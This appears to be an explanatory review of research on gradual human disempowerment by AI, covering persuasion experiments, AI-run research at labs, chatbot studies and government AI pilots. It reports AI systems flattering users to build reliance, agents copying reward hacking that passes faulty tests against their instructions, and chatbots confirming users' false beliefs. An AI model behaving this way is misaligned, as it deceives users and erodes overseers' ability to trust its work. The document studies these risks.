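The participant also acknowledged that persuasion played a part. Most of the best writers were commoners, and some of the aristocrats who read them came to believe that they should give up power. Something similar might happen if AI wrote the most engaging books and films. But the court of Louis XVI had few writers as witty as Voltaire willing to flatter it, whereas people could have as many AI writers as they wanted. If pro-human groups paid for only 1 per cent of AI writing, that might be enough to match the best work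 on the other side.

Kings are a better comparison than horses for owners and ministers, because kings also had wealth, legal authority and advisers. Their history shows that legal authority does not guarantee control, but it does not show that everyone can lose control, because every power the crown lost went to other people. Those people wanted it, organised to get it and were often willing to fight. AI that only followed instructions would do none of this, so Kulveit still has to explain what would take power from owners and ministers as Parliament took it from kings.

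### Organised resistance

Many people fought back against kings, but accounts of gradual disempowerment largely leave out such resistance. Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes this complaint in *Why do we need social singularity?*. He accepts that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback between the economy, culture and the state, but says that in their account it only makes the loss of influence worse. Feedback can also slow that loss. For example, if companies dismiss workers, the workers may vote for a party that restricts AI, and the dismissals may slow down.

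Jedlička argues that people act on what they believe is coming, as savers do when they rush to withdraw their money from a bank they think will fail. Fear of very powerful AI could therefore change society before such AI exists, a break he calls a social singularity. If a forecast of human irrelevance were widely believed, people's response might prevent it from coming true. He also expects those who earn their living from AI to defend it, while those who lose their work or independence to it might form a movement against it. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the workers earlier machines displaced. Governments would also respond in different ways, so he doubts that disempowerment would spread evenly across the world.

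Organised resistance has sometimes stopped a technology. In 1978 Austria had a finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf. After years of campaigning by opponents, the government held a referendum on whether to switch it on. The chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, supported the plant, but 50.5 per cent voted against it. Parliament banned nuclear power the next month and the station has never run, though other countries went on building reactors. Jedlička says gradual scenarios leave out this kind of reversal. However, Austria gave up little by its decision, because it could get electricity in other ways and no rival gained much.

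The Luddites had no such success. In 1811 and 1812, English textile workers broke into workshops and smashed the machines that threatened their trades, but mechanisation continued. Most of them could not vote, and the law banned trade unions. The government sent thousands of soldiers, Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the authorities hanged 17 men at York in January 1813. Jedlička rightly cites the Luddites as evidence that people resist disruptive machines, but he concedes that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived.

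The Austrians won because their government accepted a vote it had lost, whereas the Luddites lost because soldiers obeyed the government's orders to suppress them. Jedlička's critique is therefore most convincing for the early stages of gradual disempowerment, when votes still count and employers still need people. It is weaker for the later stages, since Kulveit and colleagues assume that by then automated police could contain a revolt. Jedlička notes this assumption but does not show that it is wrong. He also allows that a failed uprising might strengthen the existing order for decades, and that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest suddenly broke out.

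If resistance works mainly while people are still needed, its timing matters more than its strength. One of Jedlička's present-day examples is the American screenwriters' campaign for rules on AI. In 2023 the screenwriters went on strike for nearly five months and won limits on how studios could use AI. The studios still needed writers to make films and programmes at the time.

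## Experiments on persuasion, advice and machine preferences

Researchers can test some of the steps that might lead a society to stop needing people, though no experiment can show how that society would treat them. For example, researchers can test whether people still improve decisions that AI could make alone.

### Human review of AI decisions

A firm has a practical reason to keep human reviewers if a person and an AI together do better than the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

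When people outperformed the AI, the two together did better than either alone, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse. One AI spotted fake hotel reviews with 73 per cent accuracy, compared with 55 per cent for people and 69 per cent for the two together. In a bird identification task, where the AI was also 73 per cent accurate, people scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with its advice. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

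A reviewer helps only if she corrects more mistakes than she introduces. Suppose she catches half of an AI's mistakes. If the AI is right 73 per cent of the time, she can wrongly overrule about 18 per cent of its correct answers before she does more harm than good. If it is right 99 per cent of the time, she can wrongly overrule only about one in 200. Human review therefore becomes harder to justify as AI improves, even if reviewers remain just as skilled.

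Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 420 papers, and found much the same pattern. Teams of people and AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experimenters had tested the AI alone. AI agents searched for and read the papers, and the researchers checked samples of just 30 papers at each stage.

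Doctors fit the pattern less clearly. In the randomised trial *From Tool to Teammate*, 70 clinicians diagnosed cases with 75 per cent accuracy using their usual resources, and with 82 or 85 per cent when they worked with an AI, depending on whether the clinician or the AI gave an opinion first. The AI alone scored 90 per cent, but its lead over the teams could have been due to chance.

The best evidence that people still add something comes from *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026), which analysed data on 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People got 55.5 per cent right alone and OpenAI's GPT-4o got 71 per cent, but people who could discuss the questions with GPT-4o did better than either. They improved even on questions the AI couldn't solve alone. Conversation seems to matter, because in a second dataset 1,621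 people received advice they couldn't discuss, and on every question the AI got wrong they did worse than people working alone. However, GPT-4o is far weaker than the models of late 2026, so there was more for people to add.

People might also supervise AI better if they found out how their decisions turned out. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only 10 had told participants the right answers as they went along. When people got both feedback and explanations of the AI's advice, teams tended to beat the better partner. With explanations but no feedback, they clearly did worse. None of the experimenters had deliberately varied feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain this. Feedback may also come too late to help,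 as with Catalini and colleagues' start-up investor.

On the whole, these experiments support the assumption that AI will replace people because it does their work better. But they measure performance at tasks the researchers chose. A human reviewer at a mining company might also ask whether the company should dig the mine at all, and an accuracy score doesn't measure that.

### An adviser that people stop checking

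People who seldom catch an AI's mistakes may stop looking for them. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* models this mathematically, so its results follow from assumptions rather than observations of people. In its example, a driver asks an assistant for directions and finds they are usually right. A year later she follows them turn by turn and could not work out the route herself, though she still wants to go to the same places.

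Let ε be the fraction of her behaviour that follows the advice. After each message it becomes

(1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε),

where η is how strongly the message builds reliance and δ is how quickly reliance fades. The adviser wants her approval, and she approves more of an adviser she relies on. In each round it can give the most helpful answer, or a slightly less helpful one that makes her more dependent, perhaps by flattering her.

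In the model's worked example, reliance does not fade. When the adviser sends a flattering message, it loses 0.1 units of approval now, but the person it advises comes to rely on it more, by 1 per cent of the remaining distance to complete reliance. Complete reliance would bring one unit of approval per round, so the first such message gains about 0.01 units in every later round. The adviser values each round 5 per cent less than the one before, so it needs 15 later rounds to make up for the lost approval. It therefore never flatters her in conversations of 15 rounds, but does in conversations of 16. If the relationship had no fixed end, the adviser would flatter her for 64 rounds, until advice governed about 47 per cent of her behaviour, and then return to the most helpful answers.

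Developers could remove this incentive by wiping the adviser's memory and restarting it before flattery becomes worthwhile, provided that the user's reliance resets too. They could instead cap the adviser's influence, which would limit how much more control the user can lose. Neither measure would reverse decisions that the adviser had already steered, and wiping its memory would also make it less useful. The model assumes that people either follow advice or do what they would have done anyway, but a driver might infer from the directions that there is traffic ahead and choose her own way around it. The results also cover only one adviser and one user. In a whole country, the officials who would have to cap the advisers' influence may rely on such advisers themselves.

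### Changing people's minds

If AI could change what voters want, people might keep their votes but lose much of their influence over policy. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing AI with human persuaders, with a total of 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The table shows how much each kind of persuader changed participants' ratings, compared with a non-political chat.

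| Persuader | Shift in agreement (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They helped choose the topics, were paid for their preparation time, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them were coached by practising against the AI that had beaten them and seeing what it would have said in their place, but their results did not improve by a statistically significant amount.

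The debaters matched the AI's persuasiveness only when the researchers made it write about as briefly and slowly as a person. Normally it replied almost at once with nearly 300 words, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. With these limits, the AI made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants could barely tell when a persuader was making things up.

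In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and AI increased it by 21.3 pence. Neither effect was detectable when participants received another bonus about four and a half months later. The AI's effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, when the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

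All these participants had agreed to a conversation and were paid for it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instead tested persuasion on people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some voters unknowingly used a version instructed to argue against their views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used the ordinary version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about the same policy at the end.

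The single open conversation moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points. Eight weeks of covert argument moved it by 1 point, which is within the margin of error. A more sensitive three-question scale showed a small shift from the covert argument, about a tenth as large as the shift from the open conversation.

The chatbot had few chances to persuade users covertly, and four in ten never encountered its argument, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Hearing the argument also had little effect, since people whose habits gave the chatbot more openings heard it more than twice as often but changed their views no more than other users did. Users of the covert version also rated it as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

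A determined company could persuade more effectively than Velez and colleagues did, since they used restrained instructions and did not train their model to persuade, though they also chose a policy on which opinions should be easy to move. Together, the two sets of experiments suggest that AI is very persuasive when people listen to its argument, and much less so when it has to work that argument into a conversation about something else.

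In both, however, researchers decided what the AI would argue for. The results are therefore better evidence about the power of whoever gives AI its instructions, which is Davidson's worry, than about a culture that drifts with nobody in charge. Neither group of researchers tested whether machines could also change opinion by writing most of what people read, without trying to persuade anyone of anything in particular.

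### Machines that choose machine-written text

People could lose business to machines if AI systems did the buying and favoured each other's work. In *AI–AI bias* (2025), Laurito, Davis, Kulveit and colleagues gave five language models pairs of descriptions of the same product, scientific paper or film, one written by a person and the other by a model. The models recommended which item to choose, and a small group of people made the same choices without knowing who had written each description. The table shows how often each group chose the item with the machine-written description.

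| Item and writer | Chosen by people | Chosen by models |
|---|---|---|
| Products, GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Products, GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
| Papers, GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Papers, GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Films, GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Films, GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

The human choices help test whether models prefer machine-written text simply because it is better. For products, at least, people clearly disagreed with the models. But only 13 people took part, all research assistants, and the models are several generations old.

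Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the same data to see whether models favour their own writing in particular. On average they chose it 1.9 percentage points more often than the general preferences of writers and choosers would predict, which is within the margin of error. In the runs where the data allow a check, about 40 per cent of choices typically depended on the order of the two descriptions rather than on their text. The original researchers had shown every pair in both orders, so this order effect probably hid part of the preference for machine writing rather than creating it. Żatuchin collected no new choices, so the reanalysis doesn't show whether newer models have the same preference.

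A shared preference among machines for a style of writing is less threatening than loyalty among them, because people can adopt the style. A shopkeeper, for example, can ask a chatbot to write her advertisements. Laurito and colleagues call the cost of doing this a "gate tax", which would fall hardest on people who can't afford good AI or don't want to use it. They consider it more speculative that the bias would push people in general out of the economy. That would require AI agents that trade on their own account.

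### Habits that pass between agents

Kulveit and colleagues suggest that ideas could one day spread from machine to machine without needing human hosts. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested a simple version of this by studying whether cheating spreads among AI agents. In 17 experiments planned in advance, about 20,000 agents received programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty, so correct code would fail it. Their instructions forbade them to write code just to pass that test, and told them to report any problem they could not solve.

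Only 7 per cent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams whose members could read each other's earlier work, 94 per cent of agents cheated after seeing that the system had accepted a teammate's cheating, compared with 4 per cent of those that had seen only honest work. The acceptance seems to have mattered as well as the example, because copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent when the record showed that an audit had later reversed it.

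Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one agent in each that always cheated. Each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. On one problem, the share of cheats rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds, but stayed at 12 per cent in networks where honest agents posted warnings. On another problem, the cheat did not spread, and all 3,055 submissions followed the rule.

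Having an AI reviewer reject cheats did little to stop agents from copying them. The reviewer turned down all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34 per cent of the agents that then saw a cheat copied it. Warnings worked far better if they arrived before the system had accepted a cheat. A company that let AI agents check each other's work would therefore need a person or another system to spot bad habits early.

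Most of the experiments used one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and all involved programming. When Vaid showed accepted cheats to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, so not all AI models share this weakness.

The habit of cheating also mostly failed to pass to new agents, as it would have to in a culture without human hosts. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, against 32 per cent of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent.

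### From the laboratory to whole societies

An experiment isolates a cause by changing one thing and holding the rest constant. In a society, other people would respond to the change, which could make its effect on the society much smaller than its effect on a participant. If AI buyers preferred machine-written advertisements, nearly every seller would soon use them and nobody would gain an advantage. If one company's chatbot argued for a policy, a rival's might argue against it.

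The effect could also be larger, because people who change their minds may persuade their friends, and a single company's chatbot could push millions of users in the same direction at once. Even a small effect can decide a vote when opinion is evenly divided. A shift of 1 percentage point would have reversed Austria's vote against its nuclear power station.

Gradual disempowerment is also supposed to take years or decades, while most of these experiments lasted between a few minutes and a few weeks. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the effects faded, which suggests that one conversation has little lasting effect, but nobody has tested whether a lifetime of conversations would have more.

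The claim that institutions stop serving people they no longer need is the hardest to test. A government could test part of this claim by randomly choosing some benefit offices to let AI decide every claim for benefits, while the others kept human review. After five years, researchers could check whether staff in each group could still overrule the AI and whether claimants' complaints still changed anything. The experiment couldn't show how a state would behave if it no longer needed its citizens, because every office would still belong to a state that did.

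## Records of AI in use: laboratories, conversations and governments

The companies that build AI also use it heavily, and in 2026 some began to publish figures on how much of their own work it does. These figures are an early measure of human irrelevance in one profession, because a company whose AI could design its successor without help would no longer need its own researchers. Chatbot conversations and government trials show more broadly which decisions people are handing over to AI.

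### Code and research at Anthropic

Anthropic's Claude models wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026). Their share was just over 80 per cent in May and a few per cent before February 2025, according to Anthropic's June essay *When AI builds itself*. Each engineer now contributes more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024.

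Anthropic accepts that counting lines of code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The figures also don't show that people write less code than they used to, since a tenth of 45 times the old amount is still 4.5 times as much. But the engineers' job now consists largely of telling Claude what to build and reviewing the result.

Research has passed to AI more slowly. Anthropic's own models rated Claude as leading 26 per cent of research and development work in August, according to the company's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The figure was 1 per cent in March, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Claude worked alongside people on more than 90 per cent of research, but none of the measured work was fully autonomous. The rating scale comes from Epoch AI, an independent research organisation,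 but any bias in how Anthropic's models judge Claude's contribution would also bias the 26 per cent figure.

In a project that Anthropic published in April, people still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, but Claude agents designed every experiment. The agents had to find out whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0 per cent meant doing no better than the weak supervisor, and 100 per cent meant matching a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23 per cent in a week. The agents reached 97 per cent in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing, though the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

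People may not keep the job of choosing a research direction either. Anthropic collected 129 moments from early 2026 when a researcher had pursued an unproductive approach, and asked several models what they would have done next. Another Claude, which could see how each session ended, judged the suggestions. It preferred the model's choice to the researcher's 51 per cent of the time for the best model of November 2025, and 64 per cent for the best of April 2026. The test shows that the models improved quickly, but not that Claude has better judgement than researchers, because Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher went wrong.

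Much of the checking is automatic as well. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, and the company screened every action before an agent could carry it out. KSL reports more than a billion screening decisions that month, with about one in 47,000 actions blocked. That is over 370 a second, too many for people to have made, though people presumably decided what the screen should block. A Claude reviewer also reads proposed changes to the company's code. When Anthropic tested it on old code, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the Claude website.

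Anthropic expects human review to delay the rest of the work if people cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it. One employee described days when everything works and "nothing I do matters", and other days when everything breaks and the employee has no idea why. The days when everything breaks are more worrying for human control, because someone who no longer understands a system will struggle to take over from it.

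### How much faster research has become

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 times the old pace if other companies' models are included, and ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks.

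Outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers.

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much help each researcher must be getting if overall progress has doubled. Progress comes from bigger training runs as well as better algorithms. If training runs grow only at their old rate, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' work and also computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, then

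speed of improvement = √(research work × computing for experiments).

With the same amount of computing, research work must therefore increase four to nine times, the square of two to three. Cotra raises this to about ten, because researchers find the easiest improvements first and each new one takes more work. She stresses that this estimate is very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about twelve.

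Even a tenfold speed-up would not show that the researchers are close to irrelevant. A researcher who gets ten times as much done might be making a necessary choice at every step, or might be approving what Claude would have done anyway. A laboratory could find out by sending the researchers home for a month and measuring how much progress slowed.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that its own progress had not sped up significantly and that about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The company attributed the unusually good results of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing and organisational investment.

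Anthropic and Google count different things, so the contrast between them is smaller than it looks. If an engineer tells an AI what to change and the AI writes every line, Anthropic counts the code as written by AI, while Google counts the change as one that needed a person. AI also writes most of Google's production code. The two laboratories may work in much the same way, though their reports on the speed of progress conflict.

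Google's account changed within weeks. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, The News International reported. AI agents already control part of the computing that Google uses to develop future Gemini models, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement*. Delegating the allocation of computing differs from delegating code-writing, because whoever allocates computing decides which ideas get tested. The share of computing that agents control, and how easily a manager can reclaim it, would be better measures of human control than the share of code that AI writes.

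### What AI development still needs from other people

An AI company could automate all its own research and still depend on people elsewhere. Anthropic names chip making, the expansion of power grids and the capacity of data connections among the possible limits on AI. The table lists the main kinds of human work involved, with a rough guess at what would happen if people stopped doing it.

| Need | What people do | If they stopped |
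|---|---|---|
| Chips | Run the factories and build their equipment, such as the lithography machines that the Dutch company ASML makes for the most advanced chips | Existing computers would keep working, but developers could add few more |
| Electricity | Operate power stations and mend lines | Data centres would run on batteries and generators, then shut down |
| Construction | Build and wire data centres and substations | Computing would stop growing once existing sites were full |
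| Repair | Replace failed chips, cables and cooling pumps | Capacity would shrink as parts wore out |
| Money | Buy AI services and invest in data centres years before they pay | Developers would have to train smaller models, or fewer |
| Legal permission | Approve building work, grid connections and chip exports | Projects would stall or move |

Automation can take over most repair work and still leave a necessary part of it to people. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3.1 on about 16,000 chips, mostly from confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Software handled nearly all of them, and engineers had to intervene substantially only three times. But software can only route work around a failed chip. As long as a technician has to replace it, AI lacks the full autonomous restoration that would make people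 dispensable in Lo and Zhao's model.

Ordinary citizens have the most direct say over legal permission. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large data centre after residents objected to its demand for water and power. The developer then pursued the project outside the city limits. A local veto can push a data centre elsewhere, but only a government with authority over every site the developer might choose can stop it altogether.

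AI development can also depend on people without depending on most people. Chip engineers and grid operators could halt it, but they are a tiny part of the workforce and might use their position to bargain for higher pay instead of for everyone else's influence. Customers and taxpayers are far more numerous, but they matter to AI companies only while they have money to spend.

### What people hand over in conversation

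Most people don't help build AI and use it as a chatbot. In a January 2026 economic report, Anthropic found that just over half of the conversations on Claude's website were collaborative, rather than the person handing over a whole task. Among businesses that connect Claude to their own software, most use was automated. People who collaborate with AI can still disagree with it, but some stop doing so.

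Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic and three co-authors looked for such cases in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. Two of them, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had also written the original paper on gradual disempowerment with Kulveit. In *Who's in Charge?*, they measure three ways in which a conversation could distort someone's judgement:

- **Beliefs about reality.** The AI confirms something false or unfounded. In some severe cases it told users that glitches and coincidences proved that they were victims of organised surveillance.
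- **Value judgements.** The user asks the AI to decide what is right or who is a good person. Some users let it label their partners as toxic or abusive and tell them to leave.
- **Actions.** The user lets the AI make personal decisions or write personal messages. Some people asked for every line of a romantic exchange, including when to send it, and used the replies almost unchanged.

One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one graded the potential for distortion in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. When the researchers compared the stronger model's grades with those of human graders, over 95 per cent were within one level. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, since a model that called every moderate case severe would meet it.

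Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer, though each appeared in more than one in 10,000. At 0.076 per cent, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 severe cases of distorted beliefs daily. The risk also depends heavily on the subject. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1 per cent of those on software development, which made up about 40 per cent of use.

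The AI seldom invented falsehoods. More often it flattered users by agreeing with what they already believed, and they returned for more. Users asked it for moral verdicts and ready-made messages, and few pushed back, unlike in the usual picture of an AI that manipulates people against their will.

A risky conversation may do no harm, so the researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. They found people acting on false beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and people regretting actions the AI had guided in 0.018 per cent. Some had sent messages that the AI drafted and then told it "it wasn't me". These rates are probably too low, because most people who regret a message don't go back to the chatbot to say so. Most people who had come to believe in a conspiracy went on believing it.

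In a separate set of conversations that users rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. Anthropic released new models that month, but the researchers do not attribute the increase to them. The kind of people who leave ratings may have changed, or users may have come to trust AI with more personal matters.

Users also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. People who rate a chatbot may not be typical users, and some may want to defer to it. But a company that trained its AI to win approval could unintentionally make the problem worse. A scoring model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes gave the higher score to the answer with more potential to distort judgement. These findings are some of the best evidence for Davidson's scenario in which customers prefer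 flattering AI and companies sell it to them, though they come from only one company's products.

Harm to a person's judgement is different from a loss of collective power. *Who's in Charge?* uses the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. Suppose 1,000 residents ask a chatbot to write to the council for them, and the letters misstate what many of them think. The residents as a group have still lost no power, because the council has to answer to them and they can correct their letters or vote it out. Now suppose every resident writes an accurate letter, but the council's planning system approves the development and nobody on the council can overrule it. The residents have then lost their influence over the forest, even though no one's judgement has been harmed.

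Distorted judgement could weaken collective power if it shifted many people's views in the same direction, as when one chatbot persuades most of the town that its forest is scrubland. Misleading a million people about their own partners would do serious harm, but it would not change how they voted. The Claude study cannot detect a shift shared by many people, because it grades conversations one at a time.

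### Prescriptions, tenders and laws

Governments have begun to give AI official tasks, usually with a person nominally in charge. Utah has the clearest plan for reducing that person's role. On 5 October 2026, the state began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit (Becker's Hospital Review, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). The AI can prescribe only from a short list of topical treatments.

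A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. From then until the 500th patient, a doctor reviews the AI's decisions after it has made them. After that, a doctor checks only a weekly sample. At first the doctor can stop a bad prescription, then she can only correct one, and in the end she never sees most of them. To use invented numbers, if the AI made a serious mistake with one patient in 200 and the doctor checked 20 prescriptions a week, her sample would include a mistake in only about one week in ten.

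This may be sensible for acne creams. The state can end the pilot, patients can still see a doctor, and doctors elsewhere treat acne every day, so the skill isn't being lost. The schedule matters more as a precedent. Utah already lets another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions, and officials could apply the same stages to drugs where a mistake does more damage.

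In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, an AI assistant on the government's public services website, as a minister who would make public tenders free of corruption. Ministries were to hand over decisions on tenders to Diella step by step. The presidential decree that named the new government made Rama himself responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. A human politician therefore held the legal authority, and could change the system or switch it off. Reuters reported at the time that the government had given no details of how people would oversee Diella or keep anyone from manipulating it.

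Diella's title of minister does little to clarify for the public who can challenge a tender decision. A company that loses a contract needs to know which official will hear its appeal and whether that official can see why the system chose a rival. An AI that takes no bribes also offers little protection against corruption if the people who maintain it might take them. In December 2025 a court placed the director of the agency that developed Diella under house arrest while prosecutors investigated alleged tender-rigging.

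In April 2025 the cabinet of the United Arab Emirates approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office, which was to use AI to draft laws, track their effects and suggest amendments. The government expected this to speed up lawmaking by 70 per cent, according to the Financial Times. In June 2025 the prime minister announced that an AI system would join the cabinet as an advisory member from January 2026. As an adviser, the system has no vote, and the cabinet and the rulers of the seven emirates can reject any draft.

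AI drafting takes little formal power from ordinary residents of the United Arab Emirates, who already could not overrule human drafters. The Federal National Council, which reviews federal laws, can only advise, and the rulers appoint half of its 40 members. But the government's lawyers might lose influence, because they can currently delay or soften a law they think unjust. Rulers might also come to approve drafts too long and too frequent for anyone to read, a danger that Kulveit and colleagues foresee for legislators in general.

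### Taking a task back

Someone who delegates a task keeps power over it only if they could take it back. Official rules usually cover the legal authority to do so, but that isn't enough. The person in charge must also notice when something has gone wrong, have someone else who can do the work, and be able to cope with the expense and disruption of switching.

Utah meets all these conditions for now, although its doctors will notice less as the pilot goes on. Anthropic's managers have the authority to stop using Claude for research, and their engineers could still write code by hand, but stopping would slow the company down while its rivals carried on. If METR's central estimate is right and AI accounts for most of the acceleration, work that now takes one year would take up to two. Anthropic faces the same choice as the owners of the parcel companies, who could each afford to keep human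 review only if the others did.

An agreement between companies could reduce that burden. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits on their models' abilities, and that each pass a limit only once it is good enough at understanding and monitoring AI. One measure would be pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes shared measures and writes that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. Kaplan also warns that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Pretraining loss does not depend on the later training that teaches a model to solve science problems and write code, so a model could become much more capable without its loss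 changing.

Keeping people able to do the work also takes effort. *Who's in Charge?* gives navigating by the stars as an example of a skill people can lose to satellite navigation without being disempowered, since they still get where they want to go. That is true as long as the satellites work. The US Naval Academy had stopped teaching star navigation but resumed in 2015 because an enemy might jam or hack the satellite signals. Navy officers still navigate by satellite almost all the time.

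## Labour statistics and expert forecasts

Company reports and government pilots show what is happening in individual workplaces. Labour statistics cover whole countries, but they are designed to track jobs and pay rather than influence. Expert surveys provide forecasts for decades ahead, but those forecasts are opinions.

### Measuring human influence

Kulveit and colleagues propose ways to measure human influence on the economy, culture and politics. For the economy, they would track the labour share, AI's share of output and of major corporate decisions, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. For culture, they suggest measuring how much popular material people still create and how many people have close relationships with AI. Their political measures include AI's role in courts, policy and security forces, and whether voting still changes what governments do.

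The United States publishes its labour share every quarter. AI's share of output is harder to find, because national accounts divide income into pay, profits, taxes and a few other categories, none of them specific to AI. If a company replaces a clerk with AI, part of what the clerk used to earn becomes the company's profit and part becomes revenue for the AI developer.

Even a separate line for AI in output statistics could greatly understate how much work has passed from people to AI, because these statistics value work at its price. Suppose an agency pays 100 translators £40,000 each, or £4 million a year. Later, AI does all the translating for £40,000 a year, and competition forces the agency to cut its prices to match. Spending on AI is then 1 per cent of what the translators used to earn, although AI does all the work.

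Decisions are harder still to count. Business surveys usually record whether a firm uses AI, not what the AI decides. The closest figures come from AI companies' reports on their own research, such as Anthropic's estimate of how much of its research Claude leads. A statistician would also have to settle who made a decision when AI recommended it and a manager approved it. It might be more useful to record how often managers reject AI's advice, and what happens when they do. Kulveit and colleagues consider it an open research question how to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence.

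### Workers' share of income

In the third quarter of 2026, US employees' pay and benefits were 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income, the total income from producing the country's output. According to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half of this income.

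The 49.6 per cent leaves out what self-employed people earn from their work. The total it is a share of includes sales taxes and customs duties, which go to the government, and an allowance for wear and tear on buildings and machines. The gap between this figure and the 60 per cent that Kulveit and colleagues cite therefore does not show that workers have lost ten points. *Market Power, Technological Change, and the Post-pandemic Labor Share Decline* (Garga and Olivei, 2026) lists the treatment of self-employment and of wear and tear among the difficulties of measuring the labour share.

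An invented economy shows how much these choices matter. Its total income of 100 consists of 50 in employees' pay, 5 that self-employed people earn from their work, 7 in taxes on production and imports, 16 for wear and tear, and 22 in profits, interest and rent.

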